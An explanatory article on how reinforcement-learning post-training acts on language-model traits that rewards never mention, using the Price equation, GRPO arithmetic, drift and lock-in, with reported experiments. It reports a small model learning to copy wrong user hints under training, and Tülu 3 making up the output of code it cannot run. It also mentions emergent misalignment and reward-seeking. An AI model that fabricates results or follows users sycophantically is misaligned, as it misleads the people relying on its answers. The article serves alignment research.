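# Does optimization pressure strip away non-task dispositions in trained models?

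## Traits a task does not need, and how training could act on them

Trained AI models, particularly language models, have habits that their tasks do not require. They favor certain words, choose some kinds of task over others when given the choice, and answer in a recognizable manner. A trait, or disposition, is any such measurable tendency. A non-task trait is one that the training's designers neither asked for nor built a check for. Heavy training might remove, preserve or strengthen these traits. Which of these happens affects whether a character that a developer trains into a model will last.

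A hypothetical coding model has three traits that its task does not need. It puts jokes in its code comments, chooses debugging over data entry whenever it can, and describes almost every fault as a leak in the plumbing. Real models have shown similar traits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) concerns models that kept putting goblins into their metaphors. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models pairs of work tasks and had them start on the one they picked. Technical and scientific work ranked highest and real estate lowest. Users of Anthropic's Claude models use the name "Claudish" for phrasing such as "Merge is owner-gated", which Sullivan and Koller (2026) quote in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* next to its plain translation, "only owners can merge".

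### What one training step does

A policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs for each input. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The input is the room temperature, and the possible actions are turning the heater on or off. At first the thermostat chooses at random. Each time an action brings the room nearer to 70°F, a reward (a number that scores the outcome) makes that action more likely at that temperature. After many trials, the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. For the coding model, the input is a prompt and the action is a whole answer, including any comments. The reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

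Training software computes which change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would make a sampled answer more probable. It then multiplies that change by a score based on the answer's reward, so a negative score moves the weights in the opposite direction. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to one prompt and computes each score by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the coding model writes eight programs and four pass. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing program scores +1 and each failing one scores −1.

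As Lambert explains, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same score, so a joke in a passing program gets +1 along with the code around it. If two passing programs and two failing ones contain jokes, the pushes on joking roughly cancel. If three passing programs and one failing program contain them, joking gets a net push of +2, even though the tests don't check comments. A covariance equation expresses this sum in general form. If all eight programs pass, every score equals the average, so the step gives no push in any direction.

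Many setups add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The training objective becomes expected reward minus β times the KL distance from the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the average, over answers the current policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* derives the policy that maximizes this objective. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by e raised to the power of reward/β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

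Two answers with equal reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other. If one in five of the reference model's passing programs for a prompt contains a joke, the same is true of the ideal penalized policy. But many recipes of 2026, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no such penalty. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered reward, and they set β to zero. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to where it began, because it draws on the model's own samples.

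### The stages, and where traits come in

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that the model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the coding model may have learned to joke before it received any reward for coding, by learning to simulate a type of programmer who jokes in the pretraining text.

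Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including whatever habits they contain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, as in the coding example.

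Character training uses these same methods to shape personality, values and manner. In the version Anthropic has described, researchers write out traits, and the model generates questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Lambert notes that the public literature had barely explored character training as of mid-2026.

The amount of each kind of training differs a great deal between models. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on roughly a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek ran RLVR on R1 until the model's scores levelled off, then fine-tuned on some 800,000 samples and ran reinforcement learning again. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and merge them into one. So "after reinforcement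 learning" often doesn't identify a specific point in training. If the coding model stops joking during training, the cause may be a round of fine-tuning on examples that happened to contain no jokes.

### Four relations between a trait and reward

Two tests classify traits by how they relate to reward. One is to edit the trait out of an answer, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the score changes. The other is to check whether the trait appears more often in high-scoring sampled answers than in low-scoring ones.

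| Relation to reward | What the tests show | In the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Editing it out lowers the score | Closing every bracket it opens |
| Costly | Editing it out raises the score | Jokes, where length costs reward |
| Neutral | Editing it out changes nothing, and it is equally common in good and bad answers | The plumbing metaphor |
| Merely associated with success | Editing it out changes nothing, but it is more common in good answers | Jokes, if the model jokes mostly in carefully commented programs, and those pass more often |

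A harmless trait can also be associated with failure. Training then makes the trait less common, even though it did not cause the failure.

Which of these labels fits a trait depends on the training stage and the task. In SFT, jokes are part of the target wherever the example answers contain them. In RLHF, they earn reward if the people comparing answers enjoy them. Under a plain pass-or-fail check, they don't affect the reward. A developer who finds the answers too long may then add a length penalty. The simplest kind, which *DLER* (2025) re-examines, gives zero reward to any response past a fixed limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a correct program of 1,950 tokens passes, but the same program with 80 tokens of banter scores zero. On a short problem, the same banter doesn't change the score. A joke can therefore lower the reward on hard tasks and have no effect on easy ones within a single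 run, and the mix of tasks determines how strongly training pushes against joking overall.

### Two expectations

One might expect selection to keep only traits that improve a model's score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a careful argument along these lines. It treats a model's behaviour as the combined result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that each favour certain actions in certain contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind actions that scored well, so a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces gets it selected.

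That alone does not explain why a harmless pattern should weaken. The post offers two possible reasons: broadly useful patterns get reinforced across many tasks while narrow ones do not, and tendencies that are never used may atrophy. Someone who expects stripping can add that almost any trait will lower performance at least slightly over a wide enough range of tasks. Jokes use up tokens, and a model that dislikes data entry may do it badly. The post stops well short of predicting a bare reward-maximizer. It notes that current models still behave much as pretraining left them, that many finish training without ever trying tricks that would have scored higher, and that a penalty early in training can prevent a behaviour for the rest of the run.

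The opposing view is that training will not remove a trait that does not lower reward. The main argument is that under GRPO, a trait that appears equally often in good and bad answers gets no push on average, and tasks the model always solves provide no push at all. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this view. Across their 20 models, preferences grew stronger and more consistent as capability increased, and many had no evident source in training objectives. For example, models avoided long, tedious tasks even though training often rewards doing them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study compares different models instead of following one through training, and more capable models differ in size and data as well as in how much reinforcement learning they had.

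A reward that ignores the plumbing metaphor does not push the model to drop it, but does not protect it either. Sullivan and Koller consider a reward that depends only on the final answer, so that a model's expected reward is its chance of answering correctly, summed over every chain of reasoning it might write first. They prove that this reward can rise even as the model's wording moves arbitrarily far from human language. For SFT, they prove that this distance has a finite limit, because the example answers hold the wording in place. The first result shows what is possible under such a reward, but does not predict how far the wording will move in a real run. They also found, however, that separate runs from the same starting model, on the same data, developed distinct language.

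The selection side also has an awkward case to explain. Tülu 3 writes calls to sympy, a mathematics library it cannot run, and makes up the output. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced this habit to the model's SFT data. The made-up results are often wrong, so the habit hurts performance, yet it persisted through the model's RLVR on mathematics. The model had so little RLVR that this may only mean selection had not had long to act. Much of the disagreement is about how much a trait hurts performance over the whole mix of tasks, if at all, and how long training goes on.

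### Showing, eliciting and storing

If a model stops making jokes, that could mean that the trait no longer shows in ordinary use, that nobody can bring it out any more, or that its basis has gone from the weights. People often confuse these possibilities, but the evidence for each is different.

Expression is how often a trait appears in responses to ordinary prompts. It can fall without any training. For example, OpenAI changed the prompt of its coding tool Codex to tell the model not to mention goblins, which left the weights unchanged.

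Elicitability is whether some effort, such as a request for funny comments or a brief round of fine-tuning, brings the trait back. Researchers can also test how firmly a trait holds by trying to suppress it. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes an experiment that told models to break character and used a classifier to judge which persona their answers showed. Characters that came only from a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) broke easily, while those that came from fine-tuning kept showing.

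Presence in the weights is the hardest to establish, and researchers mostly study it through a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They compute a persona vector by taking the average activations over answers that show a trait and subtracting the average over answers that suppress it. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits a simple predictor, called a probe, to the activations of two open models to predict which tasks each would choose. It then shows that pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes those choices. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines how persona vectors develop during training. It took vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints (saved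 copies of the model) and applied them to one fixed later model. For one trait, vectors from checkpoints up to 1.25 trillion tokens had no statistically clear effect, while those from 2.97 trillion tokens onward had a strong one.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's output without a matching change in its internals. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an open model through 2,400 steps of GRPO on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59 to 51 per cent, while a probe of its activations showed no trend. The recall test did not measure a trait, and the paper warns that the absence of a detectable trend does not prove that the stored information stayed constant. Still, training could similarly remove jokes from a model's code comments while leaving the internal mechanisms that produce them largely in place.

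### Measuring a trait rate

The trait rate is the share of a model's outputs, on a fixed set of prompts, that show the trait. To track it during training, researchers sample many answers from each of several checkpoints, using the same prompts and settings, and mark which answers show the trait with a word search, a classifier or another model. To measure a preference, they count the model's choices between pairs of tasks and shuffle the order, because several of the models Wang and colleagues tested strongly favoured an option for its position alone. Detecting small changes requires large samples. At a rate of 5 per cent, 1,000 independent answers give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a drop from 5 to 4 per cent between two checkpoints could easily be noise.

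The prompts must stay fixed when comparing how often a trait appears, because traits cluster in particular contexts. At one point, a single optional personality setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. If everyone had stopped using that setting, the overall rate of goblin mentions would have fallen by about two thirds with no change in the model.

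A prompt's wording can also affect whether a habit appears. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 tended to produce unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary; about 85 per cent of the uses of "elucidate" in its training data came from one coding dataset. To check whether a habit was real, they rewrote each prompt 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. A prompt set for the joking model would need the same variety, including long and short problems and formal and casual requests.

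Interpreting a lack of change between checkpoints also requires knowing how much training took place between them. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the effects of personas across the training stages of two open model families, OLMo-3 and Tülu. In OLMo-3, those effects changed by 89 per cent of their earlier size during SFT and by 87 per cent during DPO. In both families, they barely changed in the step to the final model. For Tülu 3, that step is the RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts, which is very light training by 2026 standards.

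## How a reward changes traits it never mentions

A reward that ignores jokes still pushes the coding model towards joking if jokes are more common in its passing programs than in its failing ones. The same reasoning, written in terms of probabilities, covers any trait and any training method. It gives the equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the equation for language models and check it against training runs. They compare the effect to the long tails of male widowbirds and the floppy ears of foxes bred for tameness.

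### The Price equation for one training step

For a fixed set of prompts, we can treat each pair of a prompt x and a possible answer a as one member of a population. Each pair has probability Pr(x, a) before the training step and Pr′(x, a) after it. Its weight w is the new probability divided by the old one, so an answer that training makes 10 per cent more likely has w = 1.1. Its trait score s measures how much of the trait the answer shows. For jokes, s can be 1 if the program contains a joke and 0 if it doesn't.

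The trait rate before the step is the average of s under the old probabilities, written E[s]. The rate after the step is the sum of Pr′ × s over all pairs. Since Pr′ equals Pr × w, that sum is the average of w × s under the old probabilities, or E[ws]. The new probabilities must add up to one, so the average weight E[w] is exactly 1, and E[w]E[s] is the same number as E[s]. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives E[ws] − E[w]E[s], which is the definition of a covariance:

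change in trait rate = Cov(w, s)

This assumes that a pair keeps its score. If the same answer can score s before the step and s + Δs after it, the new rate is E[w(s + Δs)], and the equation gains a second term:

change in trait rate = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs]

Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. Transmission is zero for traits measured from the text, because the same program contains the same jokes whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can matter for traits measured in the activations, because training may change the activations that the same text produces.

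If a share p of answers has a yes-or-no trait, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average weight of answers with the trait and the average weight of answers without it. Suppose 20 per cent of programs contain jokes, and a step gives those programs an average weight of 1.05. The average over all programs must stay at 1, so the others average 0.9875, and the joke rate rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.0625, or one percentage point. At a joke rate of 1 per cent, the same difference in weights would add only about 0.06 of a point. A trait that no answer shows cannot spread, even if it would have correlated with success.

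The derivation does not refer to rewards or gradients, so the equation would hold even if someone changed the model's weights at random. It is an accounting identity that splits a change that has already happened into parts. It cannot be used to forecast, because computing w requires the policy from after the step, and anyone who has that policy can sample from it and count the jokes directly. It also does not separate causes, since Cov(w, s) can be positive because joking answers tend to score better or because the few answers sampled for that step happened to favour jokes, which is drift. Finding out what a reward does to a trait requires a link from reward to w.

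### From reward to weight

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty supplies such a link, at least for the ideal policy. On a single prompt, with the old policy as the reference model, that ideal policy is

q(a) = old(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(a) = β log(q(a)/old(a)) + β log Z. If one substitutes this for the reward in the penalized objective, the terms in old(a) cancel and the whole expression becomes

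β log Z − β × KL(new, q)

The first part doesn't depend on the new policy. A KL distance is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best new policy is therefore q, and the weight of an answer is w = exp(r/β)/Z. With β = 0.5, an answer with reward 1 has about 7.4 (e²) times the weight of an answer to the same prompt with reward 0.

A trait therefore keeps its rate if it is independent of reward on every prompt. For a fixed prompt, w depends only on reward, so the trait is also independent of w and their covariance is zero for any β. The ideal policy may lose most of the old policy's failing answers and still joke exactly as often.

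A correlation between a trait and reward across a mixed set of tasks is weak evidence that training will make the trait more common. Suppose the coding model jokes in 40 per cent of its answers to easy problems and never in its answers to hard ones. Suppose also that 90 per cent of its programs pass on the easy problems and 10 per cent on the hard ones, whether or not the answer contains a joke. Joking is then strongly correlated with passing across all the programs. But the joke rate doesn't change, because w averages 1 on each prompt separately, so each answer is weighted only relative to other answers to the same prompt. The same is true of GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for answers to the same prompt.

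Equal average reward doesn't guarantee that a trait stays equally common either, if rewards can take more than two values. For example, on one prompt plain answers might always score 0.5, while joking answers score 0 or 1 with equal chance. With β = 0.25, the exponential multiplies the odds of joking by about 3.8, which raises the joke rate from 20 per cent to about 48 per cent. This happens because the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, and on this prompt all of those contain jokes. A style that makes rewards more variable can therefore become more common without earning more on average.

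### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose a trait appears in 20 per cent of a model's answers to a task, and answers with the trait succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for answers without it. Of every 100 answers, 12 succeed with the trait and 40 succeed without it. If we train the model to produce only the successful answers, in the same proportions, the trait rate rises to 12/52, or about 23 per cent. This is the limit of the exponential formula for a pass-or-fail reward as β approaches zero and the weight on failures vanishes.

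Repeating the filter on the same task changes nothing, since every remaining answer succeeds. The filter multiplies the odds of the trait (answers with it divided by answers without it) by the ratio of the two success rates, 60/50 = 1.2. With a pass-or-fail reward, no KL-penalized optimum can raise the odds by a larger factor on a single task. With β = 1, the factor is only about 1.09.

The trait can become much more common if a rise on one task raises it equally on all the others. Training on each new task then starts from the rate the previous one left and multiplies the odds by 1.2 again. The odds start at 0.25 and after 20 tasks reach 0.25 × 1.2²⁰, about 9.6, so the trait appears in just over 90 per cent of answers. If the trait instead lowers success from 60 to 50 per cent, the same 20 tasks reduce it to below 1 per cent of answers.

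| Fresh tasks | 60% success with the trait, 50% without | 51% with, 50% without | 50% with, 60% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 38% | 22% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 23% | 4% |
| 20 | 91% | 27% | 0.6% |

Even the one-point advantage would bring the trait to 90 per cent after about 180 tasks. A long training run includes many thousands of tasks, so an association too weak to notice in a few hundred samples could in principle determine whether a trait becomes universal or disappears.

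How far this happens in practice depends first on how much a change on one task carries over to others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which analyses how models trained with RLVR lose their range of strategies, derives an update rule that includes this carry-over. Under the rule, an answer's probability changes in proportion to its current probability multiplied by a sum over the sampled prompt's answers. Each answer in the sum contributes according to its own probability, its score relative to the group, and a factor K that links it to the answer whose probability is changing, even when the two belong to different prompts. The rule also includes random terms for the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. The 90 per cent figure assumes, in effect, that K links joking answers equally strongly on every task. If only half of each rise in log-odds carried over, 20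 tasks would bring the trait to about 61 per cent. With no carry-over, it would stay at 23 per cent on each task separately.

The calculation also assumes that the gap in success rates persists. If jokes go along with success only because the model jokes in carefully commented programs, training may make its programs without jokes more careful too, which would shrink the advantage of joking. Once the model solves a task every time with or without jokes, that task no longer favors joking. Real updates are much gentler than a complete filter, so one pass over 20 tasks would change the trait far less than the table shows, though a training run takes many such steps.

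Sharing also makes the variety of tasks important. Suppose a trick raises success from 50 to 75 per cent on one kind of task and does nothing elsewhere, while a general habit raises it from 50 to 60 per cent everywhere. After 20 tasks of the trick's own kind, the odds of the trick have grown about 3,300-fold and those of the habit 38-fold. If the 20 tasks are spread evenly over four kinds, the trick helps on only five of them and its odds grow less than 8-fold, while the habit's still grow 38-fold. *Physics of RL*, a post that studies the question with a toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A comment on the post adds the condition that updates must transfer between environments.

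### A simulated policy

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy simple enough to compute exactly: a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and a separate adjustable number for each of the 8,192 pairs. At the start, all 16 answers to a prompt are equally likely. Each answer has a hidden quality, drawn at random, and better answers are more likely to earn a reward of 1. Each answer also either has the trait or lacks it. The experimenters set how common the trait is and how strongly it correlates with quality. The reward depends on quality alone, so adding the trait to an answer or removing it would not change the reward.

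They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates, each on 64 prompts with eight sampled answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Across five repetitions with different random seeds, the trait became more common where it was positively correlated with quality and less common where it was negatively correlated. Reward changed in the same way in every setting, because only the trait differed between them. The running total of the covariances matched the measured trait rate, as it must when every term can be computed.

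No two prompts in the table share any numbers, so nothing the policy learns on one prompt carries over to another. The trait rose anyway, because its association with quality held on average across all 512 prompts. Hitchhiking therefore doesn't require transfer between tasks, although transfer can make it much stronger.

In a real language model, nobody can list every possible answer, so the covariance has to be estimated from samples. Soubki and colleagues used the table to see how many samples this takes. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimated total change was within about half a percentage point of the true one. With fewer, the error reached as much as 2.4 points.

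### A model that takes hints

Their second experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt also contained a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The hints were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer agreed with the hint. Each condition was run with three seeds. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight answers per question.

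They measured sycophancy, defined as a tendency to follow the user's suggestion, using 512 fixed questions. Each question had two versions, which hinted at different wrong options. The score is how often the model chose the first wrong option when the hint pointed to it, minus how often it chose that same option when the hint pointed to the other. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it guesses at random or always picks the same letter, and a model that copies every hint scores 1.

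The measure ended near zero in the control and when hints were correct 10 or 25 per cent of the time. When hints were correct 50 per cent of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three seeds. At 75 and 90 per cent, it did so in two of the three. Copying was not the only way to earn reward, since the control model learned to answer 99 per cent of the arithmetic questions correctly when they came without a hint.

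The pattern matches how useful the hints were. On a question with four options, a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time carries no information, and one that is right 10 per cent of the time is worse than a guess. From 50 per cent up, copying beats guessing, so a model that still does the sums badly can gain by it. The split between seeds is harder to explain, but GRPO itself may be one reason. A model that copies every hint gives the same option in all eight of its answers to a question, so they earn equal rewards and the update doesn't reinforce or discourage copying. A model that always does the sum correctly also earns equal rewards. Early luck could therefore determine which of the two behaviours a run reaches, and a copying model would keep copying until it happened to sample an independent answer to a question with a misleading hint. Soubki and colleagues did not test this explanation,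 and three seeds per condition are too few to estimate how often runs end in copying.

The covariance estimates agreed closely with the measurements. For each update, the experimenters sampled answers from the pre-update model and computed how much more likely the update made each one. Averaged over seeds, the summed estimates ended within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where complete copying is 1.

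Copying hints is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the trait in the table because it can earn reward directly, whereas a joke that merely appears in good programs cannot. When a hint is right, following it produces the correct answer, so editing the habit out of a response would often lower its score. The reward criteria did not include hints, but training still rewarded the habit, which then did harm on prompts where the hints were wrong.

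### Features inside a model

To measure traits in the activations, Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any point in a text. Theirs broke the activations at layer 12 of the 24-layer model Qwen3.5-2B-Base into 32,768 features. They trained this model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, for 20 updates with a small KL penalty. A feature's trait score for an answer was its highest activation in that answer.

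The experimenters picked 15 features before training. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers, around 0.26, five had the strongest negative ones, between −0.37 and −0.40, and five were controls with correlations near zero. To keep the transmission term at zero, they trained only the layers after layer 12, so that a given answer would produce the same layer-12 activations at every checkpoint.

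Across three runs, the features positively correlated with success generally became more active, and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but accuracy on the training questions kept rising after that, from about 16 per cent at the start to 63 per cent at the end. The controls changed temporarily in some cases but stayed near their initial levels overall. The features may have levelled off early because their associations with success faded, which the experimenters couldn't check because they measured the correlations only once, before training. The features may also have had little room left to move. Either explanation would contradict the assumption that a trait's advantage stays constant as the trait goes from 20 to 90 per cent.

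For the ten correlated features, the covariance estimates predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. These figures exclude the five controls because they barely changed. The equation is true by definition, so the comparison mainly tests whether 512 sampled answers are enough to estimate the covariance. It is more informative that, for these features, the initial correlation with success mostly predicted the direction of later change, which was not guaranteed. However, the correlations pooled answers to many questions, so some of them may partly reflect which questions were easy.

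A further experiment trained all 24 layers, so the same answer could produce different activations at different checkpoints. The effect of this change, called transmission, was about 2 per cent of the size of the observed change among the negatively correlated features and averaged 55 per cent among the positively correlated ones. One of the positively correlated features became less active over the first three updates in all three runs, even though it was correlated with success at the start. Training made answers that activated it more likely, which by itself would have raised its level by about 0.10, but also lowered its activation on any given answer, which reduced its level by about 0.15. Looking only at the total change would therefore give the false impression that training selected against the feature.

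The controls also moved a little in this experiment. In one run, selection over the first three updates lowered all five by more than sampling error alone would explain, and the largest fall exceeded the rise that selection produced in one of the positively correlated features. A feature that starts with no overall correlation with success can therefore still change. An update changes the probabilities of answers for many reasons at once, including their resemblance to other answers, and any of these can change how often a trait appears.

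Estimating over several updates at a time was also difficult. Between the starting model and the third update, a few sampled answers had such large weights that 512 samples were only as informative as about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues checked the result by drawing fresh answers from both checkpoints, which confirmed that the two effects on the feature that fell had opposite signs. The covariance method would be close to useless for anyone who has only the starting and final checkpoints of a long run, although counting the trait at both checkpoints would still work.

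### Trait Selection Decomposition and the limits of accounting

A second framework aims more directly at causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, by Teun van der Weij and six co-workers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The decomposition quantifies the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The team reports verifying it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Apollo Research presents such measurements as common ground for testing arguments about trait rates, which it says have so far been mostly qualitative. It hopes the measurements will let developers act on the pressure that makes a misaligned trait spread.

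Both frameworks describe changes in how common a trait is, but they break those changes down differently. In the work of Soubki and colleagues, all the changes in answer probabilities enter a single weight w. The selection term would therefore be the same whether a joke rate rose because joking programs passed more often or because of an unlucky batch. A developer who wants to stop the rise needs to know which happened, since a different reward would help in the first case and larger batches in the second. Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to distinguish such causes. The Price equation, however, holds for any training method without assumptions about how the updates work, and its transmission term covers changes in internal traits that a count of outputs would miss.

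Forecasting with the Price equation would require what Soubki and colleagues call a closure, a rule that predicts the next weights and trait scores from the present ones. The 20-task calculation uses a crude closure that assumes a constant gap in success and complete sharing between tasks. A better one could start from what a developer can measure before a run, such as the success rates of answers with and without the trait on each prompt, and how much a small update on one task changes the trait on others. Soubki and colleagues leave such a closure to future work. The closest their experiments come to a forecast is the sign of the initial correlations, which gave the general direction of change for the tracked features but not its size or timing.

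The method can also track only traits that someone has thought to score. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 of 32,768 features and didn't need to know what any of them represented, because they were testing the arithmetic. An auditor looking for an unwanted disposition would first need a reliable way to measure it, and for internal traits might have to refit that measure as training changes the model. The study used small models, with roughly half a billion and two billion parameters, and runs of at most 100 updates, so its results cannot show how large hitchhiking effects become after many thousands of updates.

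Soubki and colleagues also propose hitchhiking as one cause of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. This is mathematically possible if answers that do well on the narrow task tend to come from a generally worse character. But the only misbehaviour they measured was following wrong hints on arithmetic questions much like those in training, so they have not yet shown that hitchhiking can cause a broader change of character.

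## What happens to traits that make no difference to reward

The coding model describes faults as leaks in the plumbing equally often in programs that pass and programs that fail, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the metaphor. The metaphor may still become more or less common, because training uses small samples of answers, which can favour a neutral trait by chance. Some algorithms also favour whichever of two equally good styles is already more common.

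### Persistence

A neutral trait persists when training puts no pressure on it. This happens under GRPO when all the sampled answers to a prompt get the same score, and under exponential reweighting when the trait is independent of reward on each prompt. Soubki and colleagues tracked five control features over 20 updates, and the features stayed close to their starting levels overall. That is consistent with neutral traits persisting, but it is weak evidence about runs of thousands of updates.

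A trait that makes no difference to reward does not tend to return to an earlier rate after it changes. If SFT on humourless examples cut the joke rate from 20 to 5 per cent, later reinforcement learning that neither rewarded nor penalised jokes would keep it at 5 per cent, just as it would have kept it at 20 per cent without the SFT.

### Drift

Suppose the coding model jokes in 20 per cent of its programs, whether or not they pass, and GRPO scores a group of eight in which four pass. Jokes in passing programs raise the probability of joking, and jokes in failing programs lower it. These effects cancel on average, but passing and failing programs contain equal numbers of jokes in only about 36 per cent of groups. In the rest, joking becomes more or less likely by chance, typically by the effect of about one joke.

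These accidental pushes only partly cancel over a long run. 100 independent pushes typically add up to ten times the size of one, whereas 100 pushes in the same direction would add up to a hundred times. Drift therefore matters most when selection is weak. Averaging each update over four times as many prompts halves the typical drift, and taking twice as many steps of half the size reduces it by about 30 per cent.

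Noisy rewards add to the problem. A reward model may score equally good answers slightly differently, and GRPO magnifies these differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. After this division, eight answers with rewards between 0.70 and 0.71 can get scores as large as eight answers with rewards between 0 and 1. A pass-or-fail check avoids this when every answer passes.

Drift can also remove a trait permanently. Once very few samples contain jokes, training has little chance to reinforce them again. Biologists call a similar process genetic drift.

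The size of drift also depends on how much a model shares between prompts. Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy with 512 prompts and no numbers shared between them. If such a policy settled by luck on one answer per prompt, a neutral trait that began at 20 per cent would typically end within about two percentage points of that rate, because the 512 independent outcomes average out. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an accidental push towards joking on one problem can make it joke more on all of them. Chance may also explain why only some of Soubki and colleagues' runs became copiers when given the same hints.

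### Lock-in

Lock-in, unlike drift, has a direction. Suppose that on one prompt the coding model writes a passing program in style A with probability 0.3, a passing program in style B with probability 0.1, and a failing program with probability 0.6. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each outcome. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

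A plain policy-gradient step moves each logit by the learning rate times the outcome's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The average reward here is 0.4, so both styles have an advantage of 0.6 and failure has one of −0.4. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change as follows:

- style A: 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18
- style B: 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06
- failure: 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24

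The ratio of A to B was 3, and the step multiplies it by e^(0.18 − 0.06), which gives about 3.4. Both styles have become more common, but A's logit has risen three times as much as B's, only because the model writes A three times as often. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, about 0.49 here, which makes the step larger and raises the ratio to about 3.8 instead.

Exponential reweighting would leave the ratio at 3, whatever the value of β, because A and B have the same reward.

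Further gradient steps widen the gap. With very small steps, the ratio depends on how far the failure rate has fallen:

| Failure rate | Style A | Style B | Ratio A:B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 40% | 48% | 12% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8.0 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 |

Style B ends up rarer than it began, even though it always passes. Lock-in slows as failures become rarer, because the advantage of passing shrinks towards zero. If a model started with the same ratio but only 5 per cent failures, the ratio would rise only from 3 to 3.07 in the first step.

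The same effect can make a trait less common even when it is equally common in good and bad answers. Suppose half of the coding model's programs pass and 20 per cent of each half contain jokes, with a separate logit for each of the four combinations. One step with learning rate 1 raises the logit for passing programs with jokes by 0.05 and lowers the one for failing programs with jokes by 0.05. These changes cancel, but the joke rate still falls slightly, to 19.7 per cent. Among passing programs it falls to 17.7 per cent, because passing programs without jokes were more common and so their logit rose more. A neutral trait's rate can therefore change even when the average push on it is zero.

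Whether lock-in happens also depends on how the model stores its choices. Suppose one number set the chance of passing and another set the share of passing programs in style A. Expected reward would depend only on the first number, so its gradient with respect to the second would be zero, and a plain gradient step would leave the ratio at 3. A real language model matches neither arrangement, since the same weights affect correctness and style across many prompts. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives an update rule for such models that weights answers by their current probabilities, and researchers have measured losses of variety in models trained with RLVR. But the toy arithmetic cannot show how strong lock-in will be in a particular model.

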